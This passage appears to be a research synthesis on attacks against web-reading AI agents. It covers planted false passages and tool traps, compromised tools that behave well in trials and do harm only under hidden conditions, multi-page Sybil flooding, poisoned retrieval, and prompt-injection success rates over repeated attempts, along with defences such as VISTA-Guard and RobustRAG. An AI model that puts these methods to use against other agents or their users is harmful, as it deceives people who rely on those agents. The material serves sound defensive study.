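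GPT-4o entered such a trap in 94.6 percent of runs, and still did so about half the time when the fakes were crude and had suspicious journal names. For most models that fell in, the invented papers took up between 44 and 73 percent of retrieval steps. Llama-3-70B had an entry rate of only 5.6 percent because it rarely used its tools properly. It did so in 8 of 450 runs, and it fell into the trap in 7 of those 8.

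The researchers repeated both tests on newer models, with false passages making up half of the search results in the first test:

| Model | Wrong verdicts after false passages | Runs that entered a trap | Retrieval steps spent on invented papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 46.5% | 99.0% | 56.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% | 31.8% |
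| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% | 52.8% |

Newer models resist false passages better than older ones did, and the best of them get out of traps sooner, but they still enter traps often. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was the hardest to mislead with false passages, entered a trap in more than half of its runs.

To find out whether the two weaknesses are connected, Zhan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from the features of a run whether one attack would succeed, then tested it on the other attack. It scored 0.55 in one direction and 0.58 in the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Tone and hedging helped predict when false passages would work, and the agent's pattern of tool calls helped predict when a trap would. Because the warning signs for one kind of attack are nearly useless for the other, a developer has to test for both.

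The paper also claims that resistance to one attack often increases vulnerability to the other. Its results for individual models don't support this. In the table above, the two models that best resisted false passages also entered the fewest traps. Among the older models, excluding Llama, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on both tests. There are too few models here to be sure, but the results suggest that better models tend to resist both attacks somewhat better, while remaining vulnerable to each.

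### Behaving well until it matters

An agent can try out an unfamiliar tool before relying on it. This works well for tools that are merely unreliable, because random faults are as likely to appear in a trial as in real use. Trials are a poor safeguard when someone has arranged for the tool to fail only at the important moment.

Suppose an agent is given 100 new tools, of which 90 are sound, 9 fail half the time at random, and 1 is hostile but behaves perfectly in trials. The agent calls each tool three times and discards any that fails a call. The sound tools and the hostile one all pass. Each unreliable tool passes with probability ½ × ½ × ½, or 1 in 8, so about one of the nine remains. A bad tool was nine times as likely to be unreliable as hostile before the trials, but the two are about equally likely among the tools that pass.

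*Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of safeguards against this kind of targeted deception. In each episode, an agent makes three exploratory calls to a tool and then proposes a final call, which a safeguard must allow or reject. A compromised tool has the same interface as a normal one and does harm only when the final call meets hidden conditions. For example, one search tool turns harmful only if the final call exports the results with cross-checking switched off. The test contains 1,970 episodes and includes matched safe versions, in which the task and the tool look much the same but the final call is harmless. Without these, a safeguard could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

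| Safeguard | Harmful final calls allowed | Safe final calls rejected |
|---|---|---|
| VISTA-Guard, trained on such episodes (best version) | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 judging the full record | 22.2% | 80.4% |
| Keyword rules | 93.3% | 1.5% |
| ToolShield and GuardAgent, two existing safeguards | 100% | 0% |

Yan and colleagues combine the two errors into one score. With A for the percentage of harmful calls allowed and R for the percentage of safe calls rejected,

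score = 100 − 2A − 1.5R, or zero if that is negative

VISTA-Guard, the paper's own safeguard, averaged 84.2, and the other three rows of the table scored zero. The weights are a judgement about how serious each error is, but no plausible weights would give a good score to a safeguard that allows every harmful call or rejects four safe calls in five.

Dangerous and legitimate final calls looked too similar for the safeguard to tell apart without seeing how the tool had behaved over several calls. When the researchers trained a version of VISTA-Guard on the final call alone, it allowed 4.5 percent of harmful calls but rejected 89 percent of safe ones. With the exploratory calls included, the same model allowed 4.6 percent of harmful calls and rejected 18.8 percent of safe ones.

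VISTA-Guard's success depends on the history containing signs of deception. In one episode the paper describes, the last two of three exploratory calls reported that the tool's data failed a consistency check. The other safeguards let this pass as a minor oddity, but VISTA-Guard treated it as a pattern. A tool that left no such traces would be much harder to catch, and Yan and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the safeguard. On tool families absent from its training, VISTA-Guard allowed 2.4 percent of harmful calls but rejected a quarter of the safe ones.

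### Falsity, rank and tailoring

Shah and Ozgur's hostile condition changed several things at once. The added article was false, ranked first, arrived at the start of the task, and addressed the question the agent was trying to answer. They suspect that much of the article's effect came from its rank, because models rely too heavily on the top result. But they never tested the same article at a lower rank, so they can't tell how much rank mattered.

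Two other experiments did vary rank, and found little effect. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, studied agents that search repeatedly and then write a long report. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and created documents supporting it. None of the reports reached the false conclusion without these documents, but an average of 54.7 percent did when the agent's search results included just one. The researchers had kept only documents that five models all identified as misleading when asked to check them, and three of those models also powered agents in the test. In a further test, the reports adopted the false conclusion 66.2 percent of the time when misleading documents were at the front of the results, 65.5 percent when they were spread through the list, and 64.5 percent when they were at the back.

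*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* also found no significant effect of rank for Gemini 3 Flash when the number of documents stayed the same. In one of its two settings, the success rate ranged from 63.6 to 77.3 percent depending on position, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. Still, both results suggest that a high rank helps an attacker mainly by getting the page seen, and matters much less once the agent has the page. Rank may matter more when an agent sees only titles and snippets and has to choose what to open, as in Shah and Ozgur's test.

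The timing of the false document made more difference than its rank. Zhu, Li and colleagues found that agents adopted the false conclusion in their reports 40.5 percent of the time when the document was present before the research began and 44.2 percent when it arrived partway through. The rate rose sharply when the document arrived just before the agent wrote its report. At that stage the agent has little research left to do, so it has little chance of finding a contradiction.

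Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, tested how bad information affects agents when nobody has tailored it. They gave agents questions from HotpotQA and changed only what the search tool returned. The scores below are for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and measure from 0 to 100 how closely the wording of its answer matches the correct one.

| What the search tool returned | Score |
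|---|---|
| Relevant pages | 44.8 |
| One wrong page first, then relevant pages | 39.1 |
| No evidence at all | 22.3 |
| Only wrong pages on related subjects | 9.5 |
| Only passages from pages the agent had not asked for | 4.7 |

Nobody wrote any of this material to deceive, and the wrong pages were ordinary, accurate reference text about something else. Yet an agent that received only those pages did worse than one that received no evidence. GPT-4o showed the same pattern, scoring 65.8 with relevant pages, 52.7 with no evidence and 2.8 with unrequested passages. In the last case it used 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps on average, so it probably ran out of steps more often than it adopted a false belief. False information had a similar effect. When a calculator returned results off by roughly 10 percent, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell to 14 percent, compared with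 83 percent with a working calculator and 52 percent without a usable one.

Repeated bad information can therefore ruin an agent's work even when nobody intended to mislead it. Intent matters more when there is only one bad result. In the table above, one wrong page followed by relevant ones lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by about an eighth. In Shah and Ozgur's test, one false article reduced GPT-5's correct answers by 72 percent, even though the model could still reach thousands of truthful articles.

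Both studies tested GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues found it fairly robust when only its first search result was corrupted. In Shah and Ozgur's test, one tailored article in the first search reduced its correct answers by 86 percent. Tailoring is a likely reason for the difference, because a tailored article gives the agent an answer to its question, while an irrelevant passage does not. Memory may be another reason, because GPT-4o could answer about half of the HotpotQA questions from memory, whereas Shah and Ozgur deliberately designed their test so that memory would not help.

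A document can also answer the agent's exact question wrongly without a hostile author. Ahmed and colleagues tested outdated medical documents that did this, and models often followed them over correct information the models had already learned. But an honest page rarely meets all three conditions: matching the question that closely, being wrong on that exact point, and reaching the agent before a better source does. Someone who writes a page to mislead the agent can arrange all three.

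None of these experiments compares an honest mistake with a falsehood written to mislead the agent when both address the same question and appear in the same place among the same truthful pages. If the honest mistake did as much damage, careful wording would add little to an attack, and the attacker's advantage would come mostly from choosing the question and getting the page seen.

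## Does consulting more sources make an agent safer?

An agent that relies on one page has no protection if that page is wrong. It can instead read several pages and accept the answer most of them give. This works very well against independent honest errors and less well when pages copy one another's mistakes. It can fail completely when one author controls enough of the pages.

### Why errors average out

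The Marquis de Condorcet stated the underlying result in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each voter picks the right one with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with its accuracy approaching 100 percent. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

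Say an agent wants to know whether a drug is safe to take with alcohol, and it finds five independent pages that are each right 80 percent of the time. The majority is right when at least three pages are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

By reading five pages instead of one, the agent cuts its error rate from 20 percent to under 6 percent.

Now suppose one author controls some of the five pages and always publishes the wrong answer. The honest pages are as accurate as before, but they have to supply all three correct votes needed for a majority.

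| Hostile pages among the five | What the honest pages must do | Majority is right | One page picked at random is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 3 of 5 right | 94.2% | 80% |
| 1 | At least 3 of 4 right | 81.9% | 64% |
| 2 | All 3 right | 51.2% | 48% |
| 3 | Impossible | 0% | 32% |

With one hostile page among the five, the agent does barely better than it would with a single honest page. With three hostile pages, it would do better to pick a page at random, because a vote always discards the two honest pages.

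Reading more pages helps only if the hostile share is small. Let f be that share. The right answer then receives about (1 − f) × p of the votes, which is a majority when

f < 1 − 1/(2p)

If honest pages are right 80 percent of the time, the limit on the share of hostile pages is 37.5 percent. When the agent reads 15 pages and 3 are hostile, the majority is right 92.7 percent of the time, compared with 81.9 percent when it reads 5 pages and 1 is hostile. When 6 of the 15 are hostile, the majority is right 43.6 percent of the time, which is worse than when 2 of 5 are hostile.

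### One author can publish many pages

This calculation treats the hostile share as fixed, but an attacker can raise it. If eight honest pages answer a question, an attacker who adds one page controls 11 percent of the total. Adding five pages instead raises that share to 38 percent, which is past the limit.

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) analysed this problem for peer-to-peer systems, in which strangers' computers share work such as storing files. These systems often give the same task to several machines so that one bad machine can't ruin it. But participants are known only by the identities they present, and one participant can present many, which Douceur called a Sybil attack. He proved that, except under unrealistic assumptions, the attack is always possible without a central authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different participant.

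Two strangers can directly prove they are distinct only by doing something that one of them could not do alone, such as solving two hard computational puzzles at the same time. But a participant with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten participants. If the tests happen one after another, a single machine can pass as any number of participants, because it can reuse the same computing power for each test.

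An agent reading web pages can't set such a test. The nearest equivalent is the cost of running a website, which has to be low enough for a small clinic to pay, so a well-funded fraudster can afford many websites.

Recommendations between sites don't solve the problem. If a system accepts any newcomer that q existing members vouch for, an attacker who gets q identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Websites that cite one another could mislead an agent in the same way if it treats citations as a sign of reliability.

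Douceur summarized the damage in a simple rule. If a system can tolerate a share φ of faulty identities, and each faulty participant presents g of them, the system can tolerate only a share φ/g of faulty participants. A system that could cope with 30 percent of its identities being faulty could then cope with only 3 percent of its participants presenting ten each. (The exact figure is about 4 percent if the extra identities also count toward the total.)

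### When honest pages are wrong together

Honest pages are not always independent either. Health websites often take their figures from the same guideline or from one another, so a mistake in the original can appear on all of them.

In the five-page example, suppose that two of the pages copied their answer from the same original. The majority is then right 89.6 percent of the time. If three or more copied it, they decide the vote, and the figure falls to 80 percent, the same as for one page. Copying can therefore cancel all the benefit of reading more pages, but in this example it can't make the agent do worse than it would with one honest page. Three hostile pages reduced the figure to zero, because an attacker's pages agree with one another and are also always wrong, so intent matters separately from independence.

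Even when every source is honest, taking a majority vote can make an agent less accurate if most sources are wrong about the question. After official advice changes, for instance, outdated pages may outnumber current ones. If each page independently has a 30 percent chance of being current, a majority of five pages gives the current advice only 16 percent of the time, while an agent that reads one page gets it 30 percent of the time.

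An average accuracy can hide such questions. Suppose pages are right 95 percent of the time on four fifths of questions and 20 percent of the time on the rest, which again averages 80 percent. A majority of five pages is almost always right on the easier questions but right only 6 percent of the time on the harder ones. Its overall accuracy is 81 percent, about one percentage point better than reading a single page. Condorcet's result requires errors to be independent on each question, and a developer who knows only the average accuracy can't tell whether they are.

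### Voting among several agents

The same arithmetic appears in Christiano's work on amplification. His capability amplification relies on many runs, and each one can fail. If an answer depends on ten runs, each with a 1 percent chance of failing, and any failure spoils it, the answer will be bad 9.6 percent of the time. In 2016 he proposed a companion step, reliability amplification, to bring the failure rate back down.

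In the simplest version, three agents discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals. Let ε be the chance that an agent fails. If two sound agents can always outvote a bad one, the group fails only when at least two of its members do:

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ ≈ 3ε²

If ε is 1 percent, the group fails about 0.03 percent of the time. Consulting such a group at each of the ten steps would reduce the failure rate of the whole answer from 9.6 percent to about 0.3 percent.

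This best case requires the sound agents to agree on an answer. Computers that do the same sum three times get the same result unless something goes wrong, but a request for advice may have many good answers. In Christiano's example, a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks at random. If the agents can't recognize one another's answers as good, voting can't reduce the failure rate below 1 percent. Agreement is even harder when a task takes many steps. Once the group adopts the first step of one agent's plan, the others may not know how to continue it if that agent later fails. Christiano says the group would have to develop a shared plan that any member could carry on.

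The agents must also be about equally capable. A bad agent that is much more capable than the others could propose an action whose flaw they can't see. Even if the others never approve anything that looks bad to them, the bad agent could use its vote to decide between their two proposals.

For an agent that reads the web, the most important assumption concerns where failure comes from. Christiano's ε is the chance of drawing a bad agent, and a good agent is one that behaves well on every input. A misleading page is a bad input, which can fool all three agents at once. (He treats the problem of agents that fail on particular inputs separately, under the name security amplification.)

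Voting could make matters slightly worse when all the agents read the same misleading document. In the experiment by Zhu, Li and colleagues described earlier, one such document led agents to a false conclusion in 54.7 percent of reports on average. If three agents each independently had that chance of being fooled, a majority would reach the false conclusion 57 percent of the time. Three copies of one model would probably share some weaknesses, so their errors would not be fully independent.

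### How much error a learner can tolerate

The distinction between random and malicious errors is even sharper in learning theory, the mathematical study of what a program can infer from examples. The program sees many labelled examples and tries to find the rule behind them.

In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) imagined a new customs official who learns to recognize smugglers by watching colleagues search travellers. Occasionally a colleague misses a hidden package, or finds contraband that someone else put in an innocent traveller's bag. They assume that each traveller's label, smuggler or innocent, is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. The official chooses, from a fixed list of possible rules, the one that disagrees with the fewest examples.

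Consider a rule that misjudges a share d of travellers. It disagrees with an example either when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or when the rule is right and the label is wrong. The chance of a disagreement is

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

The true rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with a share η of the examples. As long as η is below one half, any worse rule disagrees with more of them. If 30 percent of labels are wrong, the true rule disagrees with 30 percent of examples, while a rule that misjudges a tenth of travellers disagrees with 34 percent. With enough examples, the official can detect the difference.

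The official can therefore learn the rule to any desired accuracy at any noise rate below one half, though more noise requires more data. At a noise rate of 45 percent, the gap shrinks from 4 points to 1, and the number of examples that Angluin and Laird show to be sufficient is 16 times as large. The official doesn't have to know the noise rate in advance, only that it is below one half.

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), studied what happens when an adversary chooses the errors. With probability β, the adversary replaces an example with anything it likes, knowing both the true rule and what the learner has inferred so far. For almost any class of rules, a learner can keep its error below ε only if

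β < ε / (1 + ε)

To be right 90 percent of the time, the learner needs fewer than about 9 percent of its examples to be malicious.

A simplified version of the proof shows why more data doesn't help. Suppose two rules agree about everyone except travellers carrying cellos, who make up a share ε of all travellers. One rule says they are smugglers and the other says they aren't. The adversary controls a share β of the examples and uses them all to show cellists with the wrong label. Honest examples of cellists make up a share (1 − β)ε. The two shares are equal when β = ε/(1 + ε), and a cellist in the data is then equally likely to carry either label. The data therefore look the same whichever rule is true, however many examples the official collects.

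A learner can limit its errors by answering at random on the disputed cases, since it will then be wrong about only half of the cellists. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) showed that learners can reduce their error this way in general, with a reasonable number of examples. If 10 percent of the examples are malicious, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is about 11 percent with fixed answers and 5.6 percent with randomized ones. Random noise at the same rate would not impose such a minimum.

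The limit on malicious errors looks much stricter than the one for voting, where five honest pages in eight were enough to win. The voting example counted only the pages that answered a single question, but the adversary in the learning problem can put all its false examples where honest ones are scarce. An attacker can do the same on the web. To supply most of the pages about a rare drug interaction, the attacker needs to outnumber only the few honest pages on that interaction, even if there are millions of good pages about medicine.

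The malicious model can be useful even without an attacker. Kearns and Li pointed out that it also covers bursts of error, such as those from transmission equipment that malfunctions repeatedly for a short time. The errors in a burst arrive together and can fall on the same few cases. A developer who can't rule this out has a reason to plan for the worst case even when the sources are honest.

### Combining passages with a guarantee

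Some defences are designed to make voting safe as long as the number of hostile passages stays within a limit set in advance. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced one called RobustRAG, for systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

An ordinary system puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, where a single hostile passage can affect how the model reads the rest. RobustRAG asks the model to answer from each passage separately, so a hostile passage can corrupt only one answer. It can also put the passages into small groups, which gives the model more information for each answer but lets one hostile passage corrupt the answer from its whole group. The system then combines the answers, using a majority vote for multiple-choice questions.

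Voting is harder when the answers are free text, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" would count as different answers. RobustRAG therefore pulls out the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer, so that a hostile passage gains nothing by repeating itself. It keeps the keywords that appear often enough and asks the model to answer the question from those alone. The minimum count is

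the smaller of 0.2 × (number of passages that gave an answer) and 3

If all ten passages give an answer, RobustRAG keeps only keywords that appear in at least two of them, so it drops an invented name from one hostile passage. If only five give an answer, the minimum falls to one, and the invented name reaches the final step. Another version of RobustRAG combines the model's predictions word by word, which loses less information in long answers.

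The guarantee is easiest to see for multiple-choice questions. Suppose the attacker can insert one passage among ten, leaving nine honest ones. If six of the nine support one answer and three support another, one extra vote cannot change the result, whatever the inserted passage contains. If the split is five to four, the attacker can force a tie, so there is no guarantee. For free-text answers, the researchers work out every set of keywords the attacker could cause the system to keep, run the model on each, and record the worst result. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

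Xiang and colleagues tested this on 100 questions from each of three question sets. The table shows results for the keyword version with a small Mistral model (7 billion parameters), except in the first row, where the system used a majority vote.

| Type of question | Right with no attack | Guaranteed right with any one hostile passage in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, recent news | 81% | 71% |
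| Short answer, recent news | 71% | 38% |
| Short answer, general knowledge | 61% | 26% |

The guaranteed figures are lower bounds, and RobustRAG did much better against two real attacks. On short answers about recent news, an ordinary system was right 5 percent of the time when the hostile passage contained planted instructions and 16 percent when it contained false information. RobustRAG was right 72 percent of the time in both cases. Answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long with the defence. The models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but the reasoning behind the guarantee doesn't depend on the model.

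Calculating RobustRAG's guarantee requires the correct answer and a set of passages known to be honest, so researchers can do it for test questions but users can't do it for new ones. RobustRAG also can't correct errors in the honest passages. If most of them repeat an outdated dose, it will reliably return that dose. And because the model reads each passage alone, RobustRAG isn't designed for questions that require combining facts from several pages. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting those into simpler questions and answering each one separately.

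RobustRAG's most important limit is that it can work only if the useful honest passages outnumber the hostile ones. Its guaranteed accuracy fell to zero when five of the ten passages were hostile, and the main tests assumed only one hostile passage. Xiang and colleagues justify assuming a small number on the grounds that an attacker is unlikely to control all of a search engine's top results. That may well be true for popular questions, but it is less convincing for obscure ones, where a few new pages might fill the results. The paper says that defending against an attacker with many pages would require changes to the search step.

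Later defences make similar assumptions. *PRA-RAG* (2026) draws several small subsets of the search results and combines the model's reading of each. Its standard test uses eight results, one of them poisoned, and subsets of three. Of the 56 possible subsets, 35 avoid the poisoned text. With two poisoned texts, only 20 would, so most subsets would contain at least one. *RAGSentinel* (2026), another defence that aims for a certified consensus, describes RobustRAG's guarantee as covering a bounded number of malicious documents.

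*RAGSentinel* also describes defences that weigh documents in other ways. AstuteRAG, for example, first prompts the model for what it learned in training, then checks the documents for conflicts with it. An attacker can't alter this knowledge at the time of the search, so it is a useful extra check. It is least useful for recent changes, which are often the reason for the search.

### What agreement is still worth

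Agreement between sources is good evidence for a claim if the sources would probably have disagreed had the claim been false. For two pages that both say yes,

strength of the evidence = (chance that both say yes if the answer is yes) / (chance that both say yes if it is no)

Two independent pages that are each right 80 percent of the time are 16 times as likely to both give the answer "yes" when it is true as when it is false (0.64 / 0.04). If one page copied the other, the ratio is 4 (0.8 / 0.2), the same as for one page. If one author wrote both pages and would have said yes regardless of the truth, the ratio is 1, so the agreement is no evidence that the answer is true.

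Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when their interests are opposed. Suppose an agent asks whether a larger dose of a drug is worth taking. A seller gains from a yes, so it might say yes 90 percent of the time when yes is the right answer and 45 percent when it isn't. The ratio of those rates gives its yes a strength of 2. A health insurer that pays for the tablets gains from a no, so it might say yes 60 percent of the time when yes is right and 5 percent when it isn't, which gives its yes a strength of 12. If their errors are otherwise independent, the two together have a strength of 24. A second seller's yes would multiply the strength by at most 2, and by less if both sellers got their claims from the same manufacturer.

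Consulting sources with opposed interests also makes an attack harder, because the attacker would have to corrupt two parties that want different things. But the sources' interests must conflict on the specific question the agent is trying to answer. Two companies that sell the same supplement compete for customers, but both gain if people believe it works. The agent must also know that each page really comes from its stated source, since an attacker could otherwise write both sides.

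This makes authentication, or proof of who published something, more useful than a larger number of sources, and it is also easier to achieve than a fair vote among them. To rely on the drug regulator, an agent only needs to know the regulator's web address and confirm that the page came from it, because the domain name system ensures that each address has one holder. To count votes from ten unfamiliar sites, the agent needs to know that they have ten different owners, which is harder because one person can hold a thousand addresses.

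Proving that identities belong to different people is expensive. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that certification by a trusted authority is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks, and that in practice someone has to check applicants manually or in person. The authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities. Douceur warned that many systems rely on an authority without acknowledging it, and can lose their protection when that authority changes its procedures for unrelated reasons.

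In the five-page example, one page that the agent knows to be honest is right 80 percent of the time. That is almost as good as a vote with one hostile page in five, and far better than a vote with two. The agent can use other pages to catch the trusted source's mistakes by acting only when another page agrees with it. If the regulator's record is right 99 percent of the time, the agent will then act on a wrong dose in at most 1 percent of lookups, even if every other page is hostile, because those pages can't get a false dose accepted while the record is correct. They can stop the agent from acting by disagreeing with the record, in which case the user may have to settle the question.

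## Does a low failure rate in tests show that an agent is safe?

A developer can't check every page an agent will read, but can test the agent on many pages and count how often it goes wrong. A low enough count is a good reason to rely on the agent when the errors in the pages are honest, and statistics gives exact limits on what the developer may conclude from it. The same count is much weaker evidence when someone is choosing the pages to mislead the agent.

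### What a clean test establishes about honest errors

Suppose an agent looks up 3,000 drug doses on a random sample of the pages it will meet in use, and does no harm in any of them. Its true rate of harm, p, may still be above zero. If p were 0.1 percent, the chance of 3,000 clean lookups in a row would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, and any higher rate would make a clean run even less likely. The developer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that p is at most about 0.1 percent. In general, the upper limit after n clean trials solves

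(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

One harmful lookup among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16 percent. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million clean lookups.

The limit applies to the whole mix of questions and can be much higher for any one kind. If only 30 of the 3,000 lookups concerned rare drugs, the limit for rare drugs alone is about 10 percent. Honest errors about rare drugs add little to the total harm, because these drugs come up just as seldom in real use, but an attacker can target those questions.

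The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that later pages come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Either assumption can fail even when nobody is attacking the agent. Fifty lookups that land on copies of one leaflet are closer to one trial than to fifty. The web also changes, and Ning and Li found that an agent's answers can shift just because its search index has grown. A developer can deal with both problems by sampling more widely and repeating the test from time to time.

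### Why the limit fails against an attacker

Testing an agent on randomly chosen web pages estimates what share of ordinary pages would make it do harm. But an attacker needs only one page that does this, and it doesn't have to exist already.

Suppose one ordinary page in 100,000 is in B. A test on 3,000 pages will then include no pages from B 97 percent of the time. If someone finds out what is wrong with one of the bad pages and publishes more like it, the agent may do harm nearly every time it reads one. The agent has not changed since the test, but the pages no longer come from the distribution the developer sampled.

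A larger sample of the same kind doesn't solve this, because no sample of existing pages can include a page that an attacker hasn't written yet. A larger sample would still turn up some of the bad pages already on the web, and the developer could fix the weaknesses they exposed.

### How repeated attempts add up

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

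1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

When q is 1 percent, the chance of at least one success is 9.6 percent over 10 attempts, 63 percent over 100 and 95 percent over 300, so a 1 percent success rate can be worse than it sounds. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1 percent success rate in a test against an adaptive adversary and describes it as a meaningful risk, not a solved problem.

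Honest errors accumulate in the same way. A user whose agent makes a mistake in 1 percent of lookups also has a 63 percent chance of at least one mistake in 100 lookups. But an attacker who sees an attempt succeed can keep using it.

An attacker on the web may not need to try repeatedly. If 10,000 agents read one page and each has a 1 percent chance of being fooled, the page will fool about 100 of them.

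### What developers report

Developers have begun to publish this kind of figure for planted instructions (indirect prompt injection). The measured rates rise with repetition, but more slowly than the formula predicts.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that model's results on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat reported on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives figures for two later models. The last column below applies the formula to the rate for one attempt.

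| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, later Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, later Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

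The gap probably exists because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed 10 percent of the time in half of all situations and never in the other half. The average success rate for one attempt is 5 percent, so the formula predicts that attackers will have succeeded in 99 percent of situations after 100 attempts at each. They will actually have succeeded in nearly all of the vulnerable half and none of the rest, or about 50 percent overall. The formula therefore overstates the average risk, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts against a user in the vulnerable half is still almost certain to succeed.

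How often attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded depended heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported that attackers had no successes in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with safeguards in place, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1 percent of the time. An average of the two results would be a poor estimate of the risk in either setting.

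Some recent models are considerably better at resisting prompt injection. In the July 2026 comparison that Schneier on Security quotes, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0 percent of the time against Anthropic's Opus 5, 16.5 percent against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published the comparison itself, using a benchmark from Gray Swan. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it covered. The following month, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 had improved too.

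An agent that passes every test may still have a failure rate above zero. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on the model as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the ones the agent will face, we could be 95 percent confident that its failure rate was at most 2.3 percent. That limit may not hold in real use, because testers chose the scenarios and attackers will choose different ones.

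Companies are hard to compare because they publish different information about their tests. VentureBeat compared safety documents issued up to May 2026 and found that only Anthropic showed how attack success rates rose over repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services, and Google published no prompt-injection test for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI later added results for GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) described low failure rates for attacks made directly through chat and higher rates for attacks through tools and outside content, which is how an attack would reach an agent reading the web.

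All these figures concern planted instructions, so even a perfect score would leave attacks by content untested.

### Measuring how hard a failure is to find

The number of attempts an attacker needs is a rough measure of how hard an agent is to attack. In 2016, Christiano proposed judging a policy's security by how hard it is to find an input on which it behaves badly, instead of by how often it behaves badly on random inputs.

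The two measures can rank agents in opposite orders. One agent might fail on one page in a thousand, in a pattern nobody can predict, so an attacker would have to try about a thousand pages to find one that makes it fail. Another might fail on only one page in a billion, but each of those pages contains the same odd phrase, which someone has posted on a public forum. The second agent would look a million times safer in random tests, yet an attacker who found the post could defeat it on the first try.

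Christiano's goal, which he called security amplification, was to use one policy to build another that is significantly harder to attack. Its counterpart, his reliability amplification, aims to reduce a policy's chance of failing at random. If one round of security amplification made bad inputs ten times as hard to find, six rounds would make them a million times as hard. After each round, developers would train a new system to imitate the result, so that the computation needed to run it didn't multiply as well. Eventually, bad inputs might be too hard for anyone to find in practice.

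Christiano's proposed method, meta-execution, keeps any one copy of the agent from seeing the whole input. He imagined an agent that fails whenever it reads the words "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, one copy might see only the word "solitaire" and answer other copies' questions about it. Another would work with a more abstract claim, such as that a certain person is not doing a certain activity, without reading the phrase itself. The copies would also vary their behaviour at random, so that an outsider couldn't easily steer them into producing the phrase among themselves.

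The attacker now has to write a page that leads the copies to produce the phrase themselves, which is probably much harder than just writing the phrase on the page. No such scheme would help an agent whose fatal phrase was as common as "one more", because the phrase would keep appearing whatever the copies did. RobustRAG, the defence that makes a model answer from each retrieved passage separately, uses similar isolation, but it separates whole passages rather than words.

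Breaking up the input helps less when the danger comes from an argument as a whole. At some point the system has to judge whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and a clever enough argument could mislead it there. Christiano hoped the agent could examine a description of its own reasoning and check whether someone who took those steps should have been persuaded. Many bad arguments would probably look less convincing when described this way.

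Amplification might not remove every weakness. An argument could convince the agent and still convince it after the agent examined how it had been convinced, then examined that examination, and so on. More amplification would then stop helping, because an attacker would never need to do more than find that argument. Christiano had great difficulty thinking of a plausible example. He was also unsure whether to call such an argument a weakness, since an argument that survives this much scrutiny may deserve to be believed.

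He later added a note that the general approach still seemed plausible, but that meta-execution clearly could not work on its own. The scheme also resembles a bureaucracy of well-behaved agents, and an organization can behave badly even if every member does its job properly. In addition, the scheme would remove only the weaknesses that the system inherited from the people it learned from, and would leave any that training introduced.

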